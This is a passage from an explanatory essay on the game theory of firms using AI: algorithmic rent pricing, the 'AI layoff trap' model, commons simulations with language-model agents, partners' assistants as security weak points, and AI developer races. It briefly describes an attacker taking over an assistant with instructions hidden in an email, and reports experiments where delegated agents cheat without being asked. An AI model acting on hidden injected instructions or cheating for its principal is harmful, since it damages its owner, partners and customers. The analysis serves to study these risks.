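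American landlords used software from RealPage that recommended rents based on private data from competing landlords, including the rents tenants had actually agreed to pay. The Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, arguing that landlords were sharing information that competitors should keep secret from each other.

Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim compared apartment buildings that had adopted pricing software with others and fitted a model of competition to their rents. They found that the software led landlords to raise rents sooner in a rising market and cut them sooner in a downturn. They also found signs of coordination among users, which they estimated cost tenants about $25 a month per apartment. In December 2024 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers put the average cost at $70 a month. Both figures depend on assumptions about what rents would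 have been in a competitive market.

RealPage agreed to settle the government's case in November 2025, without a trial, a fine or an admission of wrongdoing. The settlement bars its software from using competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and from training on such data until it is at least a year old. RealPage also agreed to change features that discouraged rent cuts and to accept a monitor. In a separate case brought by tenants, more than two dozen property companies agreed to pay over $141 million in total. Some states have passed laws on shared pricing software.

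The settlement addresses RealPage's role as a common intermediary with access to both sides' private data, much like the platform that could run a cartel for the cement makers. Two independent assistants that learn to avoid a price war are a different problem. Two language models that read public prices wouldn't violate the settlement's terms, even if they charged the monopoly price.

### When price competition hurts the firms

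Garra's price-cutting prompt came closest to producing a price war. In the seven runs without regulation, it led to an average price of 1.40, below the competitive price of 1.47, while the profit-protecting prompt led to 1.73. If each prompt produced the same price whatever the rival did, the firms' profits per round would be as follows (calculated from the test market's demand formula).

| | Rival protects profit | Rival cuts prices |
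|---|---|---|
| **Firm protects profit** | 31, 31 | 14, 29 |
| **Firm cuts prices** | 29, 14 | 19, 19 |

When both firms use the price-cutting prompt, each earns 19, which is less than the 22 it would earn at the competitive price and less than it would earn with high prices. Yet neither would gain by switching prompts alone, because its profit would drop to 14. This is a coordination game with one equilibrium that is good for the firms and one that is bad, and the bad one is mutually destructive in the weak sense.

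The trap disappears if firms can choose from more than these two prompts. Against a rival charging 1.40, a firm would earn more with a prompt that led to a slightly higher price. Its rival could then do the same, until both reached the competitive price. The high price isn't stable in a single round either, because a firm facing a rival that charges 1.73 would earn about 33 instead of 31 with a milder price cut. Real agents would also respond to each other's prices, which the table leaves out.

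A price war below the competitive level will probably end once the firms notice their losses and adjust their prompts. Competition at the ordinary competitive price can last indefinitely, and it is mutually destructive in the weak sense that both firms would earn more at the monopoly price. But customers gain from it, and firms that agreed on higher prices to escape it would be breaking antitrust law.

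## Using up something every firm depends on

Firms depend on some things that no single firm owns, such as customers' trust in sellers and the usefulness of AI search. A firm that damages such a shared resource keeps all of the gain but bears only part of the harm, like a herdsman who adds a cow to a common pasture. Similarly, a firm that replaces workers with AI saves their wages, but those workers were also customers, mostly of other firms.

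### The layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model a sector where identical firms each choose what share of their tasks to hand to AI. The result depends on four quantities:

- s is the saving per automated task, which is the wage minus the cost of the AI.
- ℓ is the spending the sector loses per automated task. It equals the wage, times the share of displaced workers' income that nothing replaces, times the share of income that workers spend in the sector.
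- k is friction. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and a higher k makes the difficulty rise faster.
- N is the number of firms.

If a firm automates a share α of its tasks and the average across all firms is ᾱ, its profit per task changes by

sα − ℓᾱ − ½kα²

compared with a sector where nobody automates. The firm's own choice makes up only 1/N of the average, so automating one more task costs it ℓ/N in lost sales. It keeps automating until the saving no longer covers that loss and the friction, which happens when s = ℓ/N + kα. The equilibrium rate is therefore

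(s − ℓ/N)/k.

If the firms maximized their joint profit, they would count the whole of ℓ and choose

(s − ℓ)/k.

The two rates differ by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, provided both fall between 0 and 100%. This gap is zero for a monopolist and grows with the number of firms. A firm's equilibrium rate doesn't depend on its rivals' choices, so automating that much is a dominant strategy. Every firm in the model can foresee the lost demand, but automating at that rate is still its most profitable choice.

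Suppose ten firms pay a wage of 1 and AI does the same task for 0.3, so the saving s is 0.7. Workers spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. With k at 1, each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks, although 35% would be best for all of them. The table shows the change in one firm's profit per task, calculated from the formula.

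| | Nine rivals automate 35% | Nine rivals automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm automates 35%** | 0.061 | −0.038 |
| **Firm automates 66.5%** | 0.111 | 0.012 |

All ten firms end up with 0.012 instead of 0.061. They are still slightly better off than before AI, so the outcome is mutually destructive only in the weak sense. Workers lose much more, as their total income falls by 47%, compared with 25% if the firms had held back.

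The firms in this example are close to the strong form. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and if they recovered less than about 26%, every firm would earn less than before any of them automated.

If AI instead costs 0.8 and there is no friction, the saving is only 0.2 per task, while ℓ is still 0.35. Automating one more task gains a firm 0.2 and costs it 0.035 in lost sales, so all ten firms automate everything. Each then saves 0.2 per task but loses 0.35 in sales, which leaves it 0.15 worse off than before. This is the strong form. A firm that rehired its workers alone would pay their wages again and still lose the sales destroyed by its nine rivals' automation, leaving it 0.315 worse off than before. The same outcome would occur with only two firms.

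Firms do worst when AI is only a little cheaper than people. Without friction, automating everything raises the profits of all ten firms once AI costs less than 0.65. With friction, cheaper AI makes firms richer but leaves the gap unchanged. In the example where AI costs 0.3, cutting its cost to 0.2 would raise each firm's equilibrium gain from 0.012 to about 0.052.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that "better" AI, meaning AI that produces more per task, makes over-automation worse. A firm with such AI can take sales from its rivals, which gives it another reason to automate. When all firms do the same, none of them gains market share. Total revenue in the model depends only on people's incomes, so the extra output just lowers the price.

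### Where the money goes

When a firm stops paying wages, the money becomes income for someone else. In February 2026 Citrini Research published a scenario in which companies replace staff with AI, demand for their products collapses and share prices fall 38%, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). The economist Brian Albrecht objected in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that every dollar of output is a dollar of income to someone. Owners of capital spend part of their income and save the rest, and their savings finance investment.

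Albrecht was answering Citrini, but his objection also applies to *The AI Layoff Trap*, whose basic version assumes that owners spend nothing in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption and find that it matters less than expected. If owners spent half their profits in the sector, the ten firms with cheap AI would still automate 63.6% of their tasks instead of 66.5%. The last tasks a firm automates save it almost nothing after integration costs, so they give the owners little to spend, while the displaced workers' spending still disappears. With AI at 0.8, owners' spending would double each firm's loss to 0.30, because owners spend less when their profits fall. Both results are calculated from the paper's formulas.

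It matters more where the money paid for the AI is spent. When AI costs 0.8 of the wage it replaces, that money goes to the AI's supplier, and in the model none of it returns to the sector. The ten firms would break even if the supplier, its staff and its own suppliers spent 19% of that money in the sector, compared with the 50% of wages that workers were spending there. So the strong form depends on an assumption about how much people outside the model spend in the sector.

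Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas answer this kind of objection by arguing that rich people already buy all the mass-market goods they want, so their extra income goes to luxuries, which mass-market firms can't quickly switch to selling. Extra saving would normally lower interest rates and encourage others to borrow and invest, but this fails if rates are already near zero or if workers' losses last too long for them to get by on borrowing. These arguments make the trap more plausible for a mass-market retailer than for the whole economy, where data center builders and luxury goods makers would gain.

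They also cite American data that seem to fit their account. In the first quarter of 2026, business investment overtook consumer spending as the largest contributor to growth. Albrecht's account also predicts this, since he expects income to move from wages to investment.

Buyers who keep their income may even gain. In the basic model, firms produce and sell as much as before, and the lost demand only lowers the price. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the losses deadweight, meaning that nobody receives what firms and workers lose, but they measure everything in dollars. When they discuss more productive AI, they accept that this understates what people can consume. By the test used for the cement makers, firms and displaced workers lose while other customers benefit from cheaper goods.

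The model also covers only one period, so no new kinds of work appear. New work would replace more of the lost income and shrink ℓ. With AI at 0.8, the firms stop losing once displaced workers recover 60% of their income. If those workers found jobs that paid more than their old ones, the externality would change sign and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider over-automation more likely because past layoffs have usually caused large and lasting losses of earnings.

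Other changes to the model matter less. Falling wages reduce both the saving from automation and the spending lost, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it unless wages fall nearly to the cost of AI. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) adds the erosion of workers' skills, so a firm that automates more makes it harder for its own former workers to find new jobs. This doesn't change the automation rates or the best tax if all firms automate equally, but the total loss is larger if they don't.

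Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models the whole economy, with wages, returns and savings all adjusting, and finds that automation can raise or lower households' consumption. Consumption falls if automation displaces many low-skilled workers, makes retraining harder and enriches only a few owners. It rises if productivity gains are larger and ownership is wider. Bayraktar calls the scenario in which consumption falls a stress test, and uses American data to place the United States near the boundary between the two outcomes.

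### When keeping staff pays only if others do

Automation may not be a dominant strategy if people add something customers will pay for. In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) study local services such as law offices and design studios, where a firm can use AI to assist its staff or to replace them. Staff cost the same however much business the firm has, while the firm pays for AI only as it uses it. But a firm with staff earns more from each extra customer, because people can check and adapt the work. Keeping staff is therefore more profitable when the local market is large, and the market is large when other firms also keep their staff.

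This invented example uses Banerjee and Wang's formulas with fixed wages. A team costs $1 million a year. For every dollar of local demand, a firm with a team earns 60 cents before paying the team, and a fully automated firm earns 15 cents. Local demand per firm is $2.5 million if every firm keeps its team and $2 million if none does. The table shows one small firm's annual profit in millions of dollars.

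| | Others keep staff | Others automate |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps staff** | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| **Firm automates** | 0.375 | 0.30 |

This is a coordination game in which all the firms earn more if they all keep their staff. Their expectations could also move them from one outcome to the other. If firms reorganize at different times and each expects the others to automate, it makes sense to automate first, which helps create the small market they feared.

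A temporary subsidy could be enough to move the market back to the good equilibrium, unlike in the layoff trap. But Banerjee and Wang also want a lasting incentive, because firms still ignore part of the benefit of their payrolls.

When many firms automate, wages fall, which makes rehiring cheaper but also reduces what workers spend. Banerjee and Wang show that both equilibria can still exist despite these effects. But an automated firm that keeps some staff also gains from lower wages, and if that gain is large enough, firms may no longer lose in the automated equilibrium.

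Banerjee and Wang treat the layoff trap as the case where the feedback from payrolls is too weak to make keeping staff worthwhile. In their illustrative figures for professional services, firms keep their staff when AI needs a lot of supervision. When AI works largely alone, either keeping staff or replacing them can be an equilibrium, and when it is more independent still, replacing them becomes the dominant strategy. A market could therefore begin as a coordination game and turn into a trap as AI improves.

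### Why they favor a tax on automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reject remedies that don't change a firm's incentive to automate one more task. A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, so it adds a constant to demand. A firm sells more whether or not it automates, and its best choice stays the same. A tax that takes a fixed share of profits also leaves that choice unchanged, because it reduces the gains from automating and from restraint by the same proportion.

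Giving workers a share of profits helps slightly, because they spend some of it in the sector. Even if the firms with cheap AI gave away all their profits, they would still automate 63.6%, down from 66.5%. No firm would share its profits voluntarily, since it would bear the full cost and receive only a tenth of the extra sales that workers' spending brings the sector. Retraining reduces the gap in proportion to the income it restores.

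An agreement among firms has to include nearly everyone. If five of the ten formed a coalition to maximize their joint profit, they would automate 52.5% while the rest stayed at 66.5%. Each member would also gain by breaking the agreement. In a repeated game, the discount factor needed to sustain restraint would be only about 0.5 in both examples (calculated with the broadband companies' formula). Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas object that the threat to retaliate is weak, because a firm can't easily observe or verify how much its rivals have automated and can't quickly undo its own investment in automation. Mass layoffs are usually public, but it is harder to detect that a firm has stopped hiring.

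Their solution is a tax per automated task that equals the damage to other firms:

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N).

The tax is 0.315 in both examples. It lowers automation from 66.5% to 35% where AI costs 0.3, and stops it completely where AI costs 0.8. A government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce ℓ and therefore the tax needed later.

Firms might still oppose the tax. With cheap AI, each firm would end up 0.049 per task worse off than before AI if the government kept the revenue, but 0.012 better off if the government did nothing about over-automation. Firms would end up 0.061 better off only if they got a refund that didn't depend on how much they automated. With costly AI, they should welcome the tax even without a refund, because no firm would automate and so none would pay it.

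American politicians and executives proposed several taxes on AI in 2026, but most are much smaller. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo suggested a 10% surcharge on what firms pay for AI tokens, the units of text a model processes. Anthropic's Dario Amodei raised the idea of a 3% levy on revenue from AI use. If token charges were the whole cost of AI, Weinberg's surcharge would lower automation from 66.5% to 63.5% in the cheap-AI example and wouldn't stop it in the other. A charge on all AI use would also affect firms that use AI to help their staff.

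To tax automation, the government would need to know which tasks a firm had automated. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that tax authorities already have most of the tools they need, but that AI is hard to define. If only one country taxed automation, the tax could also push automation abroad, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge.

Much of the published criticism is about policy and accepts the trap itself. Scott Santens, in *Economists just proved UBI can't stop AI layoffs*, argues that the result on basic income is built into the assumptions. Santens, who campaigns for basic income, believes it would help people retrain, start businesses or hold out for better jobs, all of which would restore more of their lost income. This is a fair point about the model, and the paper warns that its result doesn't cover every kind of basic income. But his evidence is that Alaska's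 annual payment to residents had no effect on overall employment, which doesn't show that such payments help people who have lost their jobs find better ones.

The newsletter Unpopular Front argues that the tax is too mild. It compares the trap to Marx's idea that competition forces firms to undermine the system they depend on, and concludes that society should coordinate investment. Neither critic tests whether the trap exists.

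### What the employment data show

If firms were getting caught in this trap, their profits would fall while they laid off many workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say this combination would be hard to explain any other way, because technology that cuts costs normally raises profits. They also say it would require more and faster displacement of workers than has happened so far.

The layoffs that employers have attributed to AI are far too small to noticeably reduce total demand. In 2025, American employers announced more than a million job cuts and blamed AI for about 55,000 of them, roughly one in twenty. The country has about 160 million jobs, so demand would hardly have changed even if all 55,000 workers had stopped spending entirely. That count may be too low because firms can also automate by leaving vacancies unfilled, or too high because AI is a more flattering explanation for layoffs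 than falling sales or earlier overhiring. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

The clearest sign of displacement is among young workers. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Stanford researchers had found a 16% relative decline in employment since late 2022 for people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap between these young workers and their peers at 19%. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, points out that research has also found more entry-level jobs where AI assists workers instead of replacing them.

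A 19% gap is large for the people affected, but it compares one group with another, so it can't show whether total wages fell, which is what the layoff trap depends on. Workers in their early twenties are also a small part of the workforce and earn less than older workers, so their lost income reduces spending by less than you would expect from their share of the workforce.

Forecasts are much more dramatic. Amodei has said that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). That would leave little time for new jobs to replace the lost income, which is the condition for the trap. Data up to late 2026 neither confirm nor rule out this forecast, but they give no reason to think firms are already in the trap.

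### Agents that share a fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether AI agents use up a shared resource. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents fish in the same lake for up to 12 months. Each month they choose their catches and then talk. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains after fishing doubles before the next month, so the agents can catch 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely.

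An agent that takes 20 tons instead of 10 leaves 40 in the lake, which grow to 80 instead of 100. It gains 10 tons now, and the group loses 20 next month. If the agents split that loss equally, its share is only 4 tons. In other versions of the game, the agents graze sheep on a common pasture or run factories that pollute a river.

Most of the models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to models not reasoning about the long-term effects of what they took. Piatti and colleagues got better results by prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that large models could sustain the resource without this prompt, while smaller ones needed it.

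Better reasoning helps in the fishery because the agents interact every month, so restraint can be an equilibrium. In the one-round layoff trap, better reasoning only makes an agent more certain that automating pays. Success at GovSim would therefore be encouraging for firms whose assistants draw on the same resource every month, but it is little evidence of whether those firms will lay off too many people.

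Most GovSim tests also give every agent the same model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses GPT-4.1 and three other models, does this to keep differences in ability from affecting the results. But competing firms can choose different models and prompts. If four agents have learned to take 10 tons each, it is safer for a fifth firm to tell its agent to take 20, at least until the others respond.

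Rules that the software enforces may offer some protection. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents fishing in a shared lake could propose rules and vote on them, and the simulation enforced the ones that passed. This raised the share of runs in which all five survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but the advantage disappeared when the lake couldn't feed them all.

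## Cutting safeguards to keep pace, and when a market tips

Firms also depend on each other's caution. A deployer can limit what its assistant may do without approval, have people review its work, and test each new version before customers use it. These safeguards cost money and can drive customers away. If one online shop's assistant pays refunds at once and another's waits a day for a human to approve them, some customers will prefer the first shop, and they won't see the fraud the second prevents.

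These costs alone don't create a trap. As with other externalities, the trouble starts when one firm's failure also hurts others.

### When a partner's assistant is the weak point

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) begins with airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but it also carries bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was checked in at Malta and reached the plane by way of Frankfurt and London, where nobody inspected it.

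Assistants that work in each other's systems create a similar risk. Suppose two travel companies sell each other's trips, and each company's assistant can make bookings in the other's system. An attacker who takes over an assistant, perhaps with instructions hidden in an email, can use it against its owner or the partner. A successful attack costs the victim 100. Without safeguards, a company has a 0.2 chance of a loss through its own assistant, and its partner has a 0.3 chance of a loss through that same assistant. Safeguards cost 17 and make a company's own assistant safe, but they can't stop an attack through the partner's assistant.

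The table shows expected losses, with the company on the left first.

| | Partner protects | Partner doesn't protect |
|---|---|---|
| **Company protects** | 17, 17 | 47, 20 |
| **Company doesn't protect** | 20, 47 | 44, 44 |

If neither protects, each loses 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 44. The second term is multiplied by 0.8 because a second attack does no further damage in this model.

This is a coordination game with one equilibrium in which both companies protect and another in which neither does. If both protect, a company that dropped its safeguards would lose 20 instead of 17. If neither does, a company that added safeguards alone would lose 47 instead of 44. The equilibrium without safeguards is mutually destructive in the weak sense, because each company loses 27 more than it would if both protected.

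Let p be the chance of a loss through a company's own assistant, q the chance of a loss through an unprotected partner, L the size of the loss and c the cost of safeguards. Both equilibria exist when

pL(1 − q) < c < pL,

which here means a cost between 14 and 20. Below 14, protecting always pays. Above 20, it never pays a company acting alone, although both companies would still be better off if both protected at any cost up to 44. In that range they face a prisoner's dilemma.

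Competition for customers can produce the same dilemma at a lower cost. Suppose safeguards slow an assistant down, so a company without them takes business worth 5 from a partner that has them. If the partner has safeguards, dropping them now costs the company 20 − 5 = 15, compared with 17 for keeping them. If the partner has none, keeping them costs 52, compared with 44 for dropping them. Dropping safeguards is now a dominant strategy, as it would be with any shift in business worth more than 3.

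The bad equilibrium depends heavily on the assumption that a second attack does no further damage. Under that assumption, protecting alone is worth little because the partner's assistant may cause the same loss anyway. If losses added up, each company would lose 50 if neither protected and 47 if it alone protected, and protecting would be worthwhile whatever the partner did. Many failures of AI assistants do add up, since a wrong refund today doesn't reduce the loss from another one tomorrow. The model fits better when one failure is ruinous, such as a leak of the whole customer database.

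The number of firms an attack can reach also matters. A bomb destroys one plane, so the risk an airline faces from others levels off as their number grows. A computer virus can spread to every machine on a network, and Kunreuther and Heal show that the value of protecting one machine alone then falls toward zero as the network grows. For a travel company with one unprotected partner, protecting alone is worth 14. With nine such partners, each with a 0.3 chance of passing on an attack, it is worth only about 0.8, because the company has a 96% chance of a loss even if it protects itself (calculated from their formula). A firm whose assistant exchanges messages with many other firms' assistants is closer to the position of a networked machine than to that of an airline.

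### How a market tips

Now suppose there are many firms, and each deals with one random partner. If a share x of firms have safeguards, a firm expects to lose 17 + 30(1 − x) with safeguards and 20 + 24(1 − x) without them.

| Share of firms that protect | Loss with safeguards | Loss without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47 | 44 |
| 40% | 35 | 34.4 |
| 50% | 32 | 32 |
| 60% | 29 | 29.6 |
| 100% | 17 | 20 |

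Protecting pays once more than half the firms do it, so half is the tipping point. In general, the tipping point is

(c − pL(1 − q))/(pqL),

or (c − 14)/6 with these numbers. If safeguards cost 15, it falls to 17% of firms, and if they cost 19, it rises to 83%.

*Supermodularity and Tipping* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2006) shows that markets can tip when each firm's gain from a choice grows as more firms make it. Here a firm's gain from protecting rises from −3 when no other firm protects to 3 when all the others do.

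If safeguards cost some firms less than others, a market can reach the good equilibrium without outside intervention. Suppose the costs are spread evenly between 13 and 18. The fifth of firms with costs below 14 use safeguards regardless of what the others do. Their adoption makes safeguards worthwhile for firms with costs up to 15.2, which brings the share to 44%. That raises the cutoff to 16.64, which covers 73% of firms, and once those firms adopt safeguards, it is worthwhile for all the rest to do so. If every firm's cost were 15.5, the average of that range, no firm would start.

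Imitation can push the market the other way. When all its partners protect, a firm without safeguards loses 20 on average, but in four years out of five it loses nothing and does 17 better than firms with safeguards. A firm that compared one of each and copied whichever did better last year would usually copy the one without safeguards. Firms avoid this mistake only if they look at enough failures, including those at other firms, to estimate the average loss.

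A vendor can move the whole market at once because its default settings reach many deployers on the same day. Suppose 30% of firms use safeguards, and a vendor that supplies another 40% turns on human approval for risky actions. If its customers leave the setting on, 70% of firms have safeguards. At that level, a firm expects to lose 26 with safeguards and 27.2 without, so the customers have a reason to keep the setting and the remaining firms have a reason to add safeguards.

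The reverse can happen just as quickly. Suppose 60% of firms use safeguards, and a vendor that supplies a third of those firms turns approval off to make its assistant faster. The share drops to 40%, and the other careful firms would now do better without their safeguards.

*Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) calls the smallest group of firms that can tip a market the minimum critical coalition, which is also the cheapest group that can do so. In this market it is just over half the firms, and a vendor with enough customers could move that many alone by changing a default. But the change wouldn't last if careless firms could take enough business from careful ones, because each deployer would then gain by turning the safeguards off again, as the travel companies did when 5 in business was at stake.

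### Why people stop checking

A deployer that requires human review still relies on its reviewers to do it properly. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models people who decide whether to check an AI system's work. Someone who stops checking saves effort right away, but the errors that get through lower the quality of information that everyone relies on. Hila argues that these individually sensible choices can add up to a prisoner's dilemma, and that the lower standard can then become locked in. The argument is theoretical and concerns individual users, but a firm's reviewers face the same temptation to skip checks, and a rule that a human must approve every refund does little if the reviewer approves them without reading.

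Less checking can also support cooperation. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as a decision to monitor a partner less. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies with higher payoffs spread through a population. When players had to give up some payoff to monitor, trusting strategies allowed more cooperation in games with a strong temptation to cheat.

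Suppose an honest partner is worth 10 a month to a firm and checking costs 3. A firm that always checks keeps 7, while one that stops after a few good months keeps 10 from then on. This saving makes cooperation more profitable, so other firms are more likely to cooperate too. But a deployer that trusts an assistant because of its record may be relying on the record of a version that the vendor has since replaced.

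*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments on delegation that used a collective-risk game, where a group risks losing its money unless its members contribute enough to reach a target. Groups succeeded more often when people chose or programmed an agent to play for them, possibly because the agent commits people to a plan and keeps them from reacting emotionally to what others do. But some people ended up with much more than others, and most participants said afterward that they would rather play for themselves.

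Other experiments in the review found that delegation makes dishonesty more likely, and that people prefer an agent that cheats without being asked. This is a reason to be careful about giving an assistant a sales target without limiting its methods. The review also describes an evolutionary model in which people cooperate less when the AI agents around them are cooperative enough to exploit. A firm whose assistant is reliably accommodating may therefore encourage others to take advantage of it.

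### Races between AI developers

The best-known models of cutting safety to keep pace are about AI developers. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues let each developer choose between working safely and cutting safety to go faster. Suppose cutting safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but carries a probability p of a disaster that makes it lose the prize. The prize is much larger than anything the developer earns along the way, and is worth proportionally more if it arrives sooner.

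Two safe developers each expect half the prize, or 0.5. Against a safe rival, a developer that cuts safety expects 1.5(1 − p) and the rival gets nothing. If both cut safety, each expects 0.75(1 − p). When p is below 67%, cutting safety is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. When p is above 33%, developers that both cut safety are worse off than if both had worked safely. Between 33% and 67%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Below 33%, the developers gain from going faster, so the model doesn't support slowing every race. Above 67%, both working safely is also an equilibrium, although imitation still tends to lead to racing until p reaches 78%.

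*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which cutting safety isn't always the best choice. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

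Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting another team win. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses

s = µ/(en),

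or full safety if µ is at least en.

With two teams and both µ and e equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half what it would be if both chose full safety. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity (e) drops to 0.5 with two teams, both choose full safety and the risk disappears. So competition creates a risk of disaster in this model only when winning matters enough and cutting safety gives a large enough advantage.

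Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% once each team knows its own capability (calculated from their formulas). A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different conclusion about information because their firms can react to each other. Two firms choose how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Both firms risk a shared disaster when the leader's capabilities get ahead of safety. The paper focuses on equilibria in which firms respond to current capabilities and safety. At low risk, racing is the only such equilibrium. At high risk, the firms slow down for safety, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, both outcomes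 are equilibria, as they were for the travel companies.

Suppose racing together raises both firms' profits by 10% a year, and safety advances at 40% of their top speed. If both slow to the pace of safety, their profits grow by only 4% a year, but they run no risk of disaster. Slowing down is better for both firms once racing carries an annual disaster hazard above 6% (calculated from the paper's formulas for a constant hazard). Even then, they may stay in the equilibrium where both race.

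If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Slow detection had the same effect in the earlier example of the broadband companies. Knowing a rival's capability can therefore lead firms to take more risk in a single contest but help them sustain restraint in a continuing one.

### Racing when everyone expects to lose

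*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies developers that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are split among more developers, each developer puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of doom rises. Once the number of developers passes a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

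Staying out doesn't protect a firm from a catastrophe that its rivals cause. Suppose four developers are racing, with a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 100, including those that stay out. A fifth firm that stays out expects to lose 20. If it joins, the risk rises to 22%, but it has a one-in-five chance of winning a prize worth 50 if there is no catastrophe. It then expects

−22 + 0.78 × 10 = −14.2,

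so it joins. All five firms are worse off than if nobody had raced, and none gains by withdrawing alone. This is the strong form of a mutually destructive equilibrium.

The fifth firm faces the 20% risk whether or not it joins, so only the 2 points it would add count against joining. *The Suicide Region* (2025) argues that such a race stops only if firms privately bear the losses from ruin, for instance through liability.

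Models differ on how much one cautious developer can achieve. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, competitors in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model should slow down if one firm credibly commits to doing so, and all of them can end up better off. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a weaker effect. When one lab adopts the pace that would be best for all, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace, and how they respond depends on the prize. In Gan's model, a common rule reduces risk much more than one lab slowing down alone.

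In Gan's main example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4%. These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and sets the strength of the contest so that the labs in the model race that fast. The model is therefore not independent evidence that the contest makes real labs race. But under its assumptions, the shared risk and ordinary impatience alone can't explain racing at that speed.

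In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each developer more resources always brings AGI sooner in expectation, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of developers. When there are few, extra resources can reduce the risk because firms also spend more on safety, while above the critical number of firms, extra resources increase it.

### What carries over to deployers

Deployers have much less to gain from being first. A broadband company that installs a faster sales assistant may win some customers, but it doesn't win the whole market forever. Han and colleagues point out that race models mostly assume the winner takes nearly everything, even though several AI products can coexist and specialize. In Gan's model, the contest for the prize explains most of the excess speed when the risk at full speed is 75%, so a model without that prize would predict much less racing.

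A deployer is also more likely to bear the losses from its own failures. If a claims assistant approves fraudulent claims, its owner pays them, whether or not competitors have safeguards. Deployers could still end up in the strong form if customers lost trust in a whole industry, or if partners' assistants kept access to the systems of a firm that had withdrawn its own assistant.

The strategic questions do carry over. A deployer that adds human review has to consider whether rivals will follow or take its customers, and it usually can't see their assistants' permissions or prompts. But a firm can demand that a partner limit its assistant's permissions before giving it access, and Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines could similarly refuse bags from carriers that don't screen them. Such demands work for the travel companies because each needs the other's cooperation, but a firm has no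 such leverage over a competitor it doesn't deal with.

### What deployers actually do

Organizations vary widely in how much AI output their employees review. In McKinsey's *The state of AI* (2025), 27% of respondents whose organizations used generative AI said employees reviewed all of its output before use. A similar share said employees reviewed 20% or less. Light review can be sensible when errors do little harm, so these answers don't show how many firms were careless.

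IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) suggests that permissions are a weak point. Of the organizations it studied, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those said they lacked proper access controls for AI. But the 97% figure has no comparison group. If nearly all other firms lacked these controls too, the figure would be weak evidence that missing controls caused the breaches.

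Incident counts have a similar limitation. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 reported AI incidents in 2024, about 56% more than in 2023. The number could rise because more people use AI or because journalists report more failures, even if each deployer is as careful as before. The count also includes deepfakes and other abuse that a company's safeguards for its own assistant wouldn't prevent.

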